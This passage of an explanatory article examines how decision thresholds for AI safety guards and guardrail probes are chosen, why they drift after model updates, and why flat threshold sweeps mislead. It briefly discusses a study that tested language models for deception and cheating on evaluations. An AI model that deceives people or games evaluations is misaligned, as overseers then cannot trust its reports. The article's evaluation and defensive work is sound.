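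On the ten prompts from the first section, with a nine-to-one cost ratio, the formula's threshold of 0.1 gives four false alarms and no misses, for a total cost of 4. A threshold of 0.35, found by search, lowers the total cost to 2. With ten prompts the difference could easily be luck, and a developer with so little data would have reason to prefer the formula if the guard had been well calibrated on other data.

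### The highest F1

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of unsafe items flagged, FP the number of safe items flagged, and FN the number of unsafe items missed. On the ten prompts, F1 is 0.80 at a threshold of 0.5. It reaches its maximum of 0.83 at a threshold of 0.35, where the guard flags all five unsafe prompts but also two of the five safe ones.

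F1 does not count safe items that the guard correctly lets through, so the best threshold changes with the mix of items in the test set. If the test set had ten copies of each safe prompt, the threshold of 0.35 would produce 20 false alarms and an F1 of 0.33. The best threshold would be 0.66, with an F1 of 0.75, even though the guard and its ROC curve would be the same.

Maximising F1 also implicitly sets a cost ratio between misses and false alarms. F1 is twice the number of correctly flagged items, divided by the number of flagged items plus the number of unsafe items. Flagging one more item that has probability p of being unsafe adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1. With calibrated scores and plenty of data, the best threshold is therefore half the best F1, and can't be above 0.5. If a guard's best F1 is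 0.7, its threshold is 0.35, which is what the cost formula gives when a miss is 1.86 times as costly as a false alarm. A less accurate guard would get a lower threshold, and so a higher implied cost for misses, even though the developer's priorities are the same.

Chiniya and colleagues used F1 to set both thresholds of Gradient-Controlled Decoding, a guard that flags a prompt only if two scores both exceed their thresholds. The scores measure how closely the prompt's gradients (the changes that training on it would make to the model's weights) resemble those of known unsafe prompts. These similarities aren't probabilities, so the cost formula doesn't apply to them. Chiniya and colleagues describe picking the best threshold on each score's own curve, but the best pair might be different. Requiring both scores to be high already removes some false alarms, so lower thresholds could work better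 together.

The paper gives two accounts of which data determined the thresholds. The method section describes curves based on 20 example prompts, ten safe and ten unsafe, which allow at most 21 operating points per score. The sensitivity analysis describes curves from ToxicChat and XSTest, which the paper also uses to report its results. If the thresholds came from those datasets, they were fitted to the test labels, and the reported results are probably somewhat too good.

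Guards with similar F1 scores can make different errors. On ToxicChat, Gradient-Controlled Decoding had an F1 of 69.9, and GradSafe, an earlier guard that uses only one of the two scores, had 70.6. GradSafe missed 33.6% of unsafe prompts and flagged 1.6% of safe ones, while Gradient-Controlled Decoding missed 27.3% and flagged 2.5%. ToxicChat has 366 unsafe prompts and 4,717 safe ones, so Gradient-Controlled Decoding caught about 23 more unsafe prompts and raised about 47 more false alarms. With this mix of prompts, that is a good trade only if a miss is more than about twice as harmful as a false alarm.

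### A false-positive budget

A developer can instead limit the share of safe messages the guard may block, and pick the threshold with the highest recall within that limit. For the ten prompts, a 20% limit gives a threshold of 0.55, where the guard flags one of the five safe prompts and four of the five unsafe ones.

This rule needs only a good ranking, so it works even with badly calibrated scores. The false-positive rate depends only on safe prompts, so the threshold can change if those prompts change, but not if unsafe prompts become rarer.

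Meeting the budget does not guarantee any minimum recall. At a 5% budget, the models that Weng and colleagues tested caught about 30% of unsafe images on average, even when the researchers picked the best wording for that budget.

Developers also have to choose the score carefully. Weng and colleagues tried selecting the wording with the lowest negative log-likelihood, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. For Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, this picked a wording that ranked images worse than chance, because it made more mistakes but was less confident in them. With thresholds set for a 5% budget, the two models caught 3.5% and 3.0% of unsafe test images, while flagging 5% of images at random would have caught about 5%.

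The table applies all four rules to the ten prompts.

| Rule | Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| Cost formula, miss nine times as costly | 0.1 | 5/5 | 4/5 |
| Highest F1 | 0.35 | 5/5 | 2/5 |
| False-positive budget of 20% | 0.55 | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| False-positive budget of zero | 0.66 | 3/5 | 0/5 |

### Selecting the threshold step by step

The cost formula gives a threshold directly. For the rules that search for one, the procedure is:

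1. Collect labelled examples that resemble the real traffic. Split them into a validation set for choosing the threshold and a test set for measuring the result, and keep near-duplicates in the same set.
2. Run the guard once on the validation set and save the scores at full precision. Record failed requests as missing, not as 0.
3. List every distinct score as a candidate threshold, and add one value above the highest score, at which the guard flags nothing.
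4. At each candidate, count all the unsafe and safe items that score at or above it, including every tied item.
5. Apply the chosen rule to these counts.
6. Freeze the threshold, along with the guard's version and the wording of its instructions.
7. Measure recall and the false-positive rate on the test set without changing anything.

The candidates in step 3 cover every operating point the guard can reach on the validation set, while an evenly spaced grid may skip some. With a budget of zero false alarms on the ten prompts, a grid of 0.1, 0.2 and so on gives a threshold of 0.7, which catches two unsafe prompts. A threshold of 0.66, one of the observed scores, catches three. A grid does much worse when scores are tightly clustered. If 99% of safe prompts score below 0.002, the right threshold for a 1% budget could be near 0.002, far below the first point on the grid.

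The threshold also depends on which prompts' scores are used as candidates. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, used only the scores of safe prompts and took the lowest one that kept false alarms within the budget. This method needs no unsafe examples. On the ten prompts, with a budget of 20%, it gives a threshold of 0.62 and misses the unsafe prompt at 0.55, which a lower threshold could have flagged without another false alarm. With thousands of safe prompts, the gaps between neighbouring scores are usually much smaller, so a smaller share of unsafe prompts should be missed this way.

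Tied scores can make a small false-alarm budget unusable. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 safe prompts score exactly 1 after rounding. A 1% budget allows ten false alarms, but even a threshold of 1 produces 30. The threshold therefore has to be above 1, where the guard flags nothing and has zero recall. Shire and Kim set the threshold to infinity in such cases. A program that sorts the prompts and cuts the list after the tenth safe one would report a recall that no threshold can achieve.

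Two thresholds that give the same decisions on the validation set may give different decisions on new data, so some evaluators set the threshold at the midpoint between neighbouring scores. Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, used a midpoint threshold outside content safety, to tell whether two commercial model services run models from the same family. Each service reported token counts for the same 30 texts, and the score was the share of texts on which the two counts differed by the same amount.

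Chen used 12 pairs of services to choose the threshold. The lowest score for a same-family pair was 0.789 and the highest for a different-family pair was 0.533, so any threshold between them separated the two groups perfectly. The candidate thresholds included the observed score of 0.789 and the midpoint of 0.661. Chen set the threshold at their average, 0.725, and froze it with a digital fingerprint of the file so that any later change would show.

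On new pairs, this threshold caught only two of the four same-family pairs that Chen could score. The other two scored 0.544 and 0.433. A threshold of 0.54 would also have separated the original 12 pairs perfectly, and it would have caught the pair that scored 0.544. No threshold that separated the original pairs perfectly could have caught the pair that scored 0.433. Four pairs are far too few to estimate the error rate, but they show that perfect separation on a small validation set can disappear on new data.

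Chen treated six of the 12 new pairs as missing because the services refused requests or left out the token counts needed to score them. Treating failed requests as missing also matters for a guard, because recording a timeout as a score of 0 turns it into a confident "safe" verdict.

### How many safe prompts a budget needs

With 1,000 safe validation prompts and a 1% false-positive budget, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. Another sample of 1,000 would have a different tenth-highest score, so the threshold depends partly on chance. If new safe prompts come from the same population and there are no ties, the true false-positive rate will fall between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of samples. With 5,000 safe prompts, the range narrows to between 0.7% and 1.3%.

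If the threshold is the tenth-highest score in a sample of 1,000 safe prompts, the true false positive rate is above 1% in about 46% of samples. A developer who has to stay within a 1% limit can use the fifth-highest score instead, which reduces that risk to about 3% but also lowers recall. It is hard to set a threshold for a very low limit because the threshold depends on so few prompts. With 100 safe prompts and a 1% limit, it depends on a single prompt.

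### From one dataset to another

These ranges apply only if the new prompts resemble the old ones, and often they don't. Weng and colleagues set thresholds on the training images of UnsafeBench, a collection of safe and unsafe images, using a budget of 5%. They then applied those thresholds unchanged to UnsafeBench's test set of 2,037 images and to HoliSafe-Bench, which has 4,031 inputs that each combine an image with a written query. The score for each input was the average over the 15 wordings.

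| Model | False-positive rate, UnsafeBench test | False-positive rate, HoliSafe-Bench | Recall, UnsafeBench test | Recall, HoliSafe-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 5.7% | 2.6% | 25.1% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.3% | 10.0% | 31.0% | 42.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 5.5% | 19.8% | 30.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 5.6% | 27.0% | 28.7% | 44.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.0% | 21.0% | 33.1% | 41.5% |
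| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 26.6% | 54.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 10.1% | 16.4% | 32.9% | 26.1% |

Six of the seven models stayed close to the budget on the UnsafeBench test set. On HoliSafe-Bench, the false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 27.0% and averaged 17.4%. The errors went in both directions, so setting every threshold a little higher wouldn't have fixed them. For Llama-3.2-11B, recall fell while false alarms rose, which means its ranking was worse on the new data and no threshold could have restored the old operating point.

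This test is demanding because the models had to judge an image together with a query instead of an image alone, and Weng and colleagues changed the instructions to match. The two benchmarks may also draw the line between safe and unsafe differently. A developer whose new traffic differs less from the validation data could expect smaller changes, although the study doesn't show how much smaller.

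Calibrating the scores didn't change the average false-positive rate on HoliSafe-Bench, which was again 17.4%. Weng and colleagues fitted a calibration curve to the averaged scores on the UnsafeBench training images and set new thresholds for the same budget. For all seven models, the selected method was Platt scaling, which passes every score through one fitted S-shaped curve. An upward-sloping curve keeps the items in the same order, so the budget rule picks the same operating point before and after calibration. Calibration did lower the ECE on HoliSafe-Bench from 16.3% to 9.7%, which would matter to someone using the cost formula.

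Single wordings gave less predictable results than the average of 15 wordings. False-positive rates on HoliSafe-Bench ranged from 0.4% to 52.1% when each model used the wording that had the lowest negative log-likelihood for it.

### After a model update

A threshold can also fail when the model changes but the prompts stay the same. Shire and Kim studied guardrail probes, which are small linear classifiers that read a chatbot's internal activations instead of its text. They trained each probe on one version of an open-weight model, set the threshold to flag 1% of safe prompts, and applied both unchanged to the next version. They tested 16 public updates, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 cases.

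The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when Mistral-7B v0.1 went from its base to its instruction-tuned version. Recall also rose, from 39.6% to 79.1%, so the guardrail had in effect become much stricter. It became less strict between the instruction-tuned versions of v0.1 and v0.2, with recall falling from 73.8% to 36.5%.

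The area under the ROC curve changed by no more than 0.0058 in each of the 18 cases. An update can move the scores of safe and unsafe prompts together, which leaves the ranking almost intact but carries many safe prompts over a fixed threshold. If the safe scores followed a bell curve, a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate would sit 2.33 standard deviations above their average, and raising all the scores by 1.3 standard deviations would push that rate to about 15%. In practice the spread of the scores changed too. Shire and Kim found that the changes in average and spread together reproduced the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases from their second group of updates, counting several layers of each model. The calculation uses the updated model's scores, so it explains the change after the fact but can't forecast it.

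The headline count probably overstates the risk from routine updates. Eight of the ten increases came from the first group of updates, which were mostly switches from a base model to its instruction-tuned version and were not chosen by a fixed rule. The second group was chosen by a rule set in advance and was closer to what a developer would meet in practice. Three of its nine updates changed the rate by a factor of two or more, and in two of those three the input format also changed. All the models had at most 9 billion parameters. Updating the chatbot wouldn't affect a separate guard model that reads only text in this way, but replacing the guard with a newer version could shift its threshold.

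The problem remained under a looser budget. With the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, the rate at least doubled in five cases and fell by more than half in one. Part of the improvement over a tighter budget comes from measuring the change as a ratio. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of one standard deviation raises a 1% rate to 9% and a 5% rate to 26%. The 5% rate grows by a smaller factor, but the shift adds more than twice as many false alarms.

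A developer can detect most of these failures by keeping the safe validation prompts, running them through the updated model and counting how many reach the old threshold. Across 156 combinations of update and layer in the first group, this count detected about 94% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved. A check based on the area under the ROC curve detected about 2% of them.

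The measured false-positive rate still depends on which safe prompts are used. When Phi-3.5-mini replaced Phi-3-mini, the rate rose by 17% on ordinary safe prompts, but the probe flagged XSTest's dangerous-sounding safe prompts about 2.2 times as often.

If the false-positive rate has moved, the developer can set a new threshold from the same stored prompts, without new labels. In the first group of cases, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. Resetting the threshold doesn't necessarily restore recall. For the Mistral update with the largest rise, the classifier caught 35.1% of unsafe prompts at the new threshold, compared with 39.6% before the update.

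## Why can every threshold give the same result?

Changing the threshold affects only the items whose scores lie between the old value and the new one. If an evaluator raises it from a to b, the guard still allows items that score below a and still flags items that score b or more. Only items that score at least a but less than b go from flagged to allowed.

The two error rates therefore change by the share of items in that interval:

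recall(a) − recall(b) = (unsafe items with a ≤ score < b) / (all unsafe items)

false-positive rate(a) − false-positive rate(b) = (safe items with a ≤ score < b) / (all safe items)

If no scores fall in the interval, both differences are zero. Precision, F1, accuracy and total cost also stay the same, because they depend only on how many safe and unsafe items the guard flags. This holds however good or bad the guard's scores are.

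The same subtraction shows how many items scored between two thresholds. For Jev, the counts in the first section imply that 60 of the 970 prompts scored from 0.50 up to 0.90.

A sweep gives the same result at every threshold when no item scores between the lowest and highest thresholds. If the results at 0.3 and 0.7 are identical, testing 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 adds no further evidence, because every threshold in that range flags the same items.

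Some programs flag only scores strictly above the threshold, so the items that change are those scored above a, up to and including b. The difference matters when scores are coarse. If a guard's ratings are 0.1, 0.2 and so on, raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 releases the items rated 0.7 under this rule, but those rated 0.6 if the program also flags scores equal to the threshold.

### Sharper scores, same ranking

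The ten prompts from the first section gave different results at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Multiplying all their log-odds by 10 makes the results the same at all three thresholds. It also makes the guard slightly more overconfident than the worst model Hu tested.

| Prompt | Original score | Log-odds × 10 | New score | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0.92 | 24.4 | 0.99999999998 | 1.00 |
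| Unsafe | 0.81 | 14.5 | 0.9999995 | 1.00 |
| Unsafe | 0.66 | 6.6 | 0.9987 | 1.00 |
| Safe | 0.62 | 4.9 | 0.9926 | 0.99 |
| Unsafe | 0.55 | 2.0 | 0.8815 | 0.88 |
| Safe | 0.41 | −3.6 | 0.0256 | 0.03 |
| Unsafe | 0.35 | −6.2 | 0.0020 | 0.00 |
| Safe | 0.28 | −9.4 | 0.00008 | 0.00 |
| Safe | 0.15 | −17.3 | 0.00000003 | 0.00 |
| Safe | 0.06 | −27.5 | 0.000000000001 | 0.00 |

Every new score is either above 0.88 or below 0.03. Thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 all flag the same five prompts, so recall is 4/5 and the false-positive rate is 1/5 each time.

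The order of the prompts hasn't changed, so the ROC curve hasn't either. The area under it is still 0.88, and all eleven operating points still exist, but they need more extreme thresholds. To catch all five unsafe prompts with only two false alarms, the threshold now has to be above 0.00008 and no higher than 0.0020. A sweep from 0.3 to 0.7 on the new scores covers only the range from 0.479 to 0.521 on the original scale.

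Rounding the new scores to two decimals loses information. The unsafe prompt that first scored 0.35 now scores 0.00, the same as three safe prompts. The only threshold that catches all five unsafe prompts is 0, which also flags all five safe ones. Six of the original eleven operating points remain, and the area under the curve falls to 0.82 if each tied pair counts as half.

The sweep from 0.3 to 0.7 gives the same three rows before and after rounding. An evaluator who sees only those rows can't tell whether rounding has removed the guard's full ranking.

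### Why the interval can be empty

Ambiguous items don't necessarily fill a gap like the one saturation produced in the sharpened example. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) built *SEA-SafeguardBench*, a safety benchmark for seven Southeast Asian countries that labels content "sensitive" when annotators reached no clear majority. Criticism of Thailand's royal family, for example, can seem acceptable to one annotator and unsafe to another. The researchers expected guards to give sensitive items middling scores, but the three models they examined often scored these items as clearly safe or clearly harmful. Adding difficult cases to a test set may therefore leave the middle of the scale almost as empty as before.

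When scores are hard labels coded as 0 and 1, no score falls between them, so every threshold between 0 and 1 gives the same decisions on any test set. A similar problem arises with services that report only a few levels. Tasawong and colleagues note that some commercial services return words such as "low", "medium" and "high", or whole numbers from 0 to 7. If an evaluator divides the numbers by 7, the scores closest to 0.5 are 0.43 and 0.57, so every threshold from 0.45 to 0.55 gives the same decisions.

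A sweep can also be flat because all the scores are on one side of the range of thresholds, as with the halved scores in the first section. For example, in *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of Ischemic Core/Penumbra—Bearing NCCT Slice Classification*, Ghosal, Ghosal and Lou (2026) added noise to brain scans, then used a separate program to remove it before running an existing image classifier. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flagged none of the 242 slices that showed stroke damage, so recall would also be zero at every higher threshold.

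The classifier still tended to rank damaged slices above others. Its average precision, which summarises precision across the ranking, was between 0.51 and 0.80 depending on the amount of noise. With 242 damaged slices out of 809, a random order would give about 0.30. So some thresholds below 0.5 were useful.

This kind of identical result is easy to mistake for a finding. In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models for deception, cheating on evaluations and similar behaviour. A judge model compared each answer with a checklist of warning signs, each weighted by how strongly it indicated the risk. The instructions for writing the checklists set 0.7 as the lowest weight, and a sign counted as "critical" if its weight was at least 0.7, so every sign was critical. For all 11 models, the share of scenarios with any warning sign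 was therefore identical to the share with a critical one. Kumarage and colleagues take this match as a sign that their scenarios elicit substantive rather than marginal risks, but the minimum weight already explains it.

Even when the scores are well spread out, a grid can be too narrow to change any decisions. On the original ten prompts, thresholds of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 give identical decisions because no prompt scores from 0.45 up to 0.55. People checking "small changes" around a default often choose a grid like this.

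The test set can also make a sweep flat. Blatantly harmful items may nearly all score close to 1, as AdvBench's did with Jev. A small test set, even a more varied one, can by chance contain no items with middling scores. If a share q of all items scores in the interval, the probability that none of n random items does is (1 − q)ⁿ. With 5% of items in the interval, a sweep is flat 60% of the time on ten items, 8% of the time on 50, and less than 1% of the time on 100.

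### When the threshold doesn't really move

Two different rules for choosing a threshold can give the same one. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three language models, BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, as guards. They tested each guard at two thresholds on 100 harmful and 100 benign items. The first threshold maximises recall minus the false-positive rate (Youden's J). The second is the lowest score of any harmful item, which guarantees perfect recall on the test set.

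| Guard | Youden threshold | Perfect-recall threshold | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.13 | 86% → 100% | 6 → 59 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 85% → 100% | 25 → 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 100% → 100% | 3 → 3 |

Llama reaches its best J at a threshold with perfect recall, so both rules give the same threshold and Llama's two columns of results are identical.

Kezins and colleagues then modelled the guards' internal representations of 10,000 harmful prompts with bell curves and estimated how much of each distribution lay above the threshold. In their abstract, they describe the coverage of GPT-2 and Llama as robust "across varying boundaries", at 90% and 80%. GPT-2's coverage rose from 90% to 98% between its two thresholds. Llama's stayed at 80% because its two thresholds were identical. They disclose this elsewhere in the paper, but it means the Llama result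 can't show that coverage is robust to a change in threshold.

The 80% is also hard to reconcile with the test results, because if Llama missed a fifth of harmful prompts like those in the test set, it would almost never catch 100 out of 100. Either the bell curves fit poorly or the 100 prompts were unusually easy. Each of the three guards scored some of the 10,000 harmful prompts at 0.07 or lower, which is some evidence that the small sample missed difficult cases. Lowering Llama's threshold below 0.80 could only have added false alarms on the 100 test prompts, but it could also have caught more harmful prompts on the larger set.

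A programming mistake can also make every threshold give the same result. The program may use the guard's written verdict instead of its score, or reload decisions saved from the first run. In either case, the code that decides whether to block doesn't use the new threshold.

Sometimes the code does use the threshold, but another rule determines the outcome. With a two-score guard such as Gradient-Controlled Decoding, lowering one threshold doesn't change the result for a prompt that fails the other test. If an evaluator counts only harmful answers that reach the user, loosening the filter doesn't change the count when the chatbot would have refused those requests anyway. The interval argument still applies to the test on a single score, but not to the final outcome.

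### Same figures, different decisions

Even a metric that depends on the decisions, such as accuracy, can stay the same when the decisions change. The guard classifies eight of the original ten prompts correctly (80% accuracy) at thresholds of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.65, but it flags seven prompts at 0.30, five at 0.50 and three at 0.65. Each increase in the threshold lets through one more unsafe prompt and one more safe one, which adds one miss and removes one false alarm.

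Recall fell from 100% to 60%, which could matter a great deal in an application where a miss is much worse than a false alarm. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy might still conclude that the threshold made no difference. Counting the flagged items avoids this mistake. A higher threshold can only remove items from the flagged set, so if the count stays the same, the same items are flagged.

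Rounding can also hide changes. On ToxicChat, one extra false alarm raises the false-positive rate by 0.02 percentage points, so a table with one decimal place may show no change.

Unchanged decisions can in turn hide changes in the underlying scores. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured this effect in language models that judge other models' output. Each judge saw the same item with two differently worded instructions, and also with one instruction repeated unchanged. In one task, the judges rated how well a summary held together from 1 to 5. For the 19 judges consistent enough to assess, agreement was on average 18.1 percentage points lower between two wordings than between two runs of the same wording.

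Bellibatlu and colleagues then reduced the same ratings to two values, with 4 and 5 as "high" and 1 to 3 as "low", which shrank the gap to 7.4 points. A change from 4 to 5 counts as a disagreement on the five-point scale but not on the two-valued one. They note that a different dividing line would shrink the gap by a different amount, and the experiment varied the wording rather than a threshold. But a guard's threshold also reduces its scores to two values, so decisions that stay the same after rewording don't show that the scores stayed the same.

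Stable decisions aren't necessarily correct. A judge that gives the same wrong answer under both wordings gets a perfect consistency score in this benchmark.

### Is a finding robust if the sweep is flat?

Suppose an evaluator reports that a guard catches 95% of unsafe prompts and calls the result robust because it was the same at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The flat sweep does rule out one worry, that the evaluator inflated the result by picking a lucky threshold in that range, since every threshold there gives 95%.

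But the sweep doesn't test whether the conclusion would hold if the guard's decisions changed, because none of them did. The evaluator calculated the recall of the same decisions three times. A program that scores each prompt 0 or 1 by coin toss also produces a flat sweep, even though its decisions are worthless.

A gap in the scores around 0.5 doesn't show that a guard classifies prompts correctly. An excellent guard should produce one, because it separates safe and unsafe prompts by a wide margin, but a guard that puts some prompts on the wrong side can produce one too. In the sharpened example, the guard gives a safe prompt 0.9926 and an unsafe one 0.0020. Both errors are far from any threshold in the sweep, and widening the gap did not fix them. The evidence that a guard separates the groups well has to come from its error rates, which the evaluator already has from a single threshold.

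A flat sweep on a large, representative sample is more informative. If none of n random items scores in the interval, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true share there is below about 3/n. For 1,000 items, that is 0.3%, so choosing a threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.3 would hardly affect the traffic the sample came from. For ten items, the exact limit is 26%, which is too loose to be much use. The calculation doesn't cover other traffic or a later version of the guard, because either can produce scores in the interval.

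Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the AI Readiness of Construction Datasets*, explain an unchanging result in these terms, though they weren't studying safety. They graded 21 public construction datasets on their readiness for use in AI. For some attributes, a program calculated the share of automated checks that a dataset passed. A share of at least 0.90 scored 1, a share from 0.70 up to 0.90 scored 0.5, and anything lower scored 0.

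Lowering the bottom cut-off from 0.70 to 0.60 changed none of the 76 scores because, as Hou and colleagues explain, no measurement fell between those values. Raising the top cut-off from 0.90 to 0.95 changed one score, for a dataset that had passed 94.3% of its checks. They call the scores stable but warn that data of different quality might need different cut-offs, and they recommend publishing the underlying shares for cases near a boundary.

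The lower cut-off could not have affected the baseline results much. Of the 76 measurements, 74 were at or above 0.90, so with the top cut-off held at 0.90, changing the lower one could have altered at most two scores. The average would have stayed close to 0.98 even with a poorly chosen lower cut-off.

An evaluator can make such a claim precise by reporting the range of thresholds and the number of decisions that changed. The table gives both for several of the comparisons above.

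| Comparison | Thresholds | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, all prompts | 0.50 and 0.90 | 60 of 970 |
| Hou and colleagues, lower cut-off | 0.60 and 0.70 | 0 of 76 |
| Hou and colleagues, upper cut-off | 0.90 and 0.95 | 1 of 76 |
| Kezins and colleagues, Llama | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0 of 200 |
| Kezins and colleagues, BERT | 0.13 and 0.48 | 67 of 200 |
| Kezins and colleagues, GPT-2 | 0.15 and 0.37 | 73 of 200 |

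Kezins and colleagues' results for Llama did not change because the threshold stayed where it was. Hou and colleagues did move their lower cut-off, but only across an interval that contained no scores, so their results did not change either.

### Sweeps that do change decisions

Tasawong and colleagues swept the thresholds of three models and found that the threshold strongly affected ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B. Both had their best F1 at a threshold of around 0.1, and F1 fell as the threshold rose. At the usual 0.5, they missed harmful items that they had scored between 0.1 and 0.5. The threshold barely affected Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose model not specially trained as a guard, which caught many harmful items but also flagged too many safe ones at almost every setting.

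Gemma ranked items about as well as the other guards despite its flat results. On prompts, its average area under the precision-recall curve was 83.8 out of 100, compared with 78.3 for ShieldGemma and 80.2 for Llama Guard. On responses, it scored 75.0, between ShieldGemma's 66.5 and Llama Guard's 77.7. A guard that ranks this well but flags too much probably has better operating points at thresholds very close to 1, where an ordinary grid tests few or no values.

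At a threshold of 0.5, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard score well below their best F1, while Gemma's F1 is about the same as at other thresholds in the sweep. Ranking the three models by F1 at 0.5 would therefore favour Gemma for a reason that has little to do with how well it recognises harm.

Scores can also be poorly calibrated when F1 changes with the threshold. With calibrated scores, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best F1, so a peak at 0.1 would imply a best F1 of only 0.2. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard rank items far too well for their best F1 to be that low, so many of their scores were too low on this benchmark.

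Kumarage and colleagues provide a better test of whether a conclusion holds when decisions change. Each of their 1,052 scenarios is scored by the weighted share of warning signs that the judge found, and a score above 0.3 counts as a detection. An answer can show some signs but not others, so intermediate scores are more likely than with a single verdict. They report that detection rates fall linearly as the threshold rises, and conclude that the scores have no natural clusters to guide the choice of threshold.

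The published figures allow a direct comparison of two thresholds. A scenario with at least one warning sign scores above 0, so the share of such scenarios is the detection rate at a threshold of 0.

| Model | Detected at 0 | Detected at 0.3 | Scenarios that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| glm-5 | 25.8% | 14.5% | 119 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.0% | 24.1% | 135 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 46.4% | 31.5% | 157 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 43.4% | 32.3% | 117 |
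| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.1% | 55.3% | 198 |
| glm-4.7 | 75.5% | 70.5% | 52 |
| Qwen3-235B | 74.1% | 72.7% | 15 |

The scores do cluster, since 74% of glm-5's scenarios score exactly 0. The same change in threshold also affects the models' rates very differently. Raising it from 0 to 0.3 changes 198 results for DeepSeek-V3.2 but only 15 for Qwen3-235B, so someone who tested only Qwen3-235B would conclude that the threshold hardly matters.

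Broad conclusions about how the models compare are more robust than specific ones. All 11 models fall into the same two groups at both thresholds. The five with the lowest rates are below 36% at 0.3 and below 47% at 0, while the other six are above 46% at 0.3 and above 59% at 0. For most of the models, more than a hundred results could change without altering this grouping.

The exact order is less reliable. Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi-K2.5 swap places, but they were too close at 0.3 for their order to mean much. The change for DeepSeek-V3.2 matters more, because its detection rate is 17 percentage points lower than Qwen3-235B's at a threshold of 0.3 but the same at 0. DeepSeek more often showed only a few of the warning signs, so its apparent advantage at 0.3 depends on whether a few signs should count as a detection.

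Even which model ranks first may depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, glm-5 has by far the lowest detection rate, but it no longer does when only the most serious results count. The 95th percentile of its scores is 0.714, and MiniMax-M2.5's is 0.672, so at a threshold of 0.69, glm-5's detection rate is at least about 5% and MiniMax-M2.5's is at most about 5%.

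## When does an unchanging result prove bad calibration?

A flat sweep gives reason to suspect bad calibration. If a guard's decisions are the same at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, every item scores either below 0.1 or at least 0.9. Read as probabilities, those scores imply at most a 10% chance of error on each item, including those that human annotators disagree on. Few guards are right that often on difficult material, so the scores are probably too extreme.

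This argument assumes that the guard makes more errors than its scores imply, and a flat sweep alone doesn't show that. Anyone who ran the sweep on labelled data already has the error counts needed to check this.

People sometimes blame calibration without checking. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports that several detectors separated attacks from harmless prompts reasonably well overall but did badly under strict false-positive limits. It attributes this largely to calibration, though it acknowledges that its experiments included no dedicated calibration study. The reported problem is that results depend too much on the threshold, which is the opposite of a flat sweep. The explanation is also doubtful, because rescaling the scores without changing their order can't change recall at a given false-positive rate. Calibration could matter only if the thresholds were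 fixed numbers or came from other data.

### Two limits on the errors

Suppose that no item scores from a up to b, so thresholds of a and b give the same decisions. If the scores are calibrated, two limits follow:

- At most a share 1 − b of the flagged items are safe.
- At most a share a of the items let through are unsafe.

The proof uses the average score in each group. Among calibrated items, 90% of those scored 0.90 are unsafe and 98% of those scored 0.98 are, so a group with 100 of each contains 188 unsafe items out of 200. That is 94%, the group's average score. The same holds for any group that includes every item within a range of scores, which gives one line for each limit:

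- Flagged items all score at least b, so their average score, and therefore their unsafe share, is at least b.
- Items let through all score below a, so their average score, and therefore their unsafe share, is below a.

The wider the flat range, the fewer errors a calibrated guard can make. If the sweep is flat from 0.3 to 0.7, a calibrated guard can be wrong on up to 30% of the items on each side of that range, but if it is flat from 0.01 to 0.99, the limit is 1%. If every score is exactly 0 or 1, a single error means the guard is not calibrated. The reasoning guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* has 99.8% of its scores at those two values, so it could be calibrated only if it were almost never wrong.

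If a service returns only a hard label such as "unsafe" and an evaluator codes it as 1, the evaluator has supplied the probability. An error then shows that 1 was a poor choice, not that the service reported a bad probability.

If scores are calibrated, at most a share 1 − t of the items flagged at any threshold t are safe, whether or not the sweep is flat. A flat sweep helps because the error counts at one threshold also apply at the others. If a paper reports its errors at 0.5 and no change up to 0.9, a reader can apply the 10% limit for 0.9 instead of the 50% limit for 0.5.

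This check requires the proportion of harmful items in the test set as well as recall and the false-positive rate, because all three determine what share of the flagged items is benign. In Hu's roughly balanced test set, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 92% of harmful items and 85% of benign ones, so about 48% of the flagged items were benign. Calibrated scores for the flagged items would have averaged only about 0.52.

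### A thousand responses

Suppose an evaluator runs a guard on 1,000 responses and gets the same decisions at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. The guard flags 200 responses, and annotators judge 40 of them (20%) to be safe. All 200 scored at least 0.9, so if the scores were calibrated, at most about 10% would be safe.

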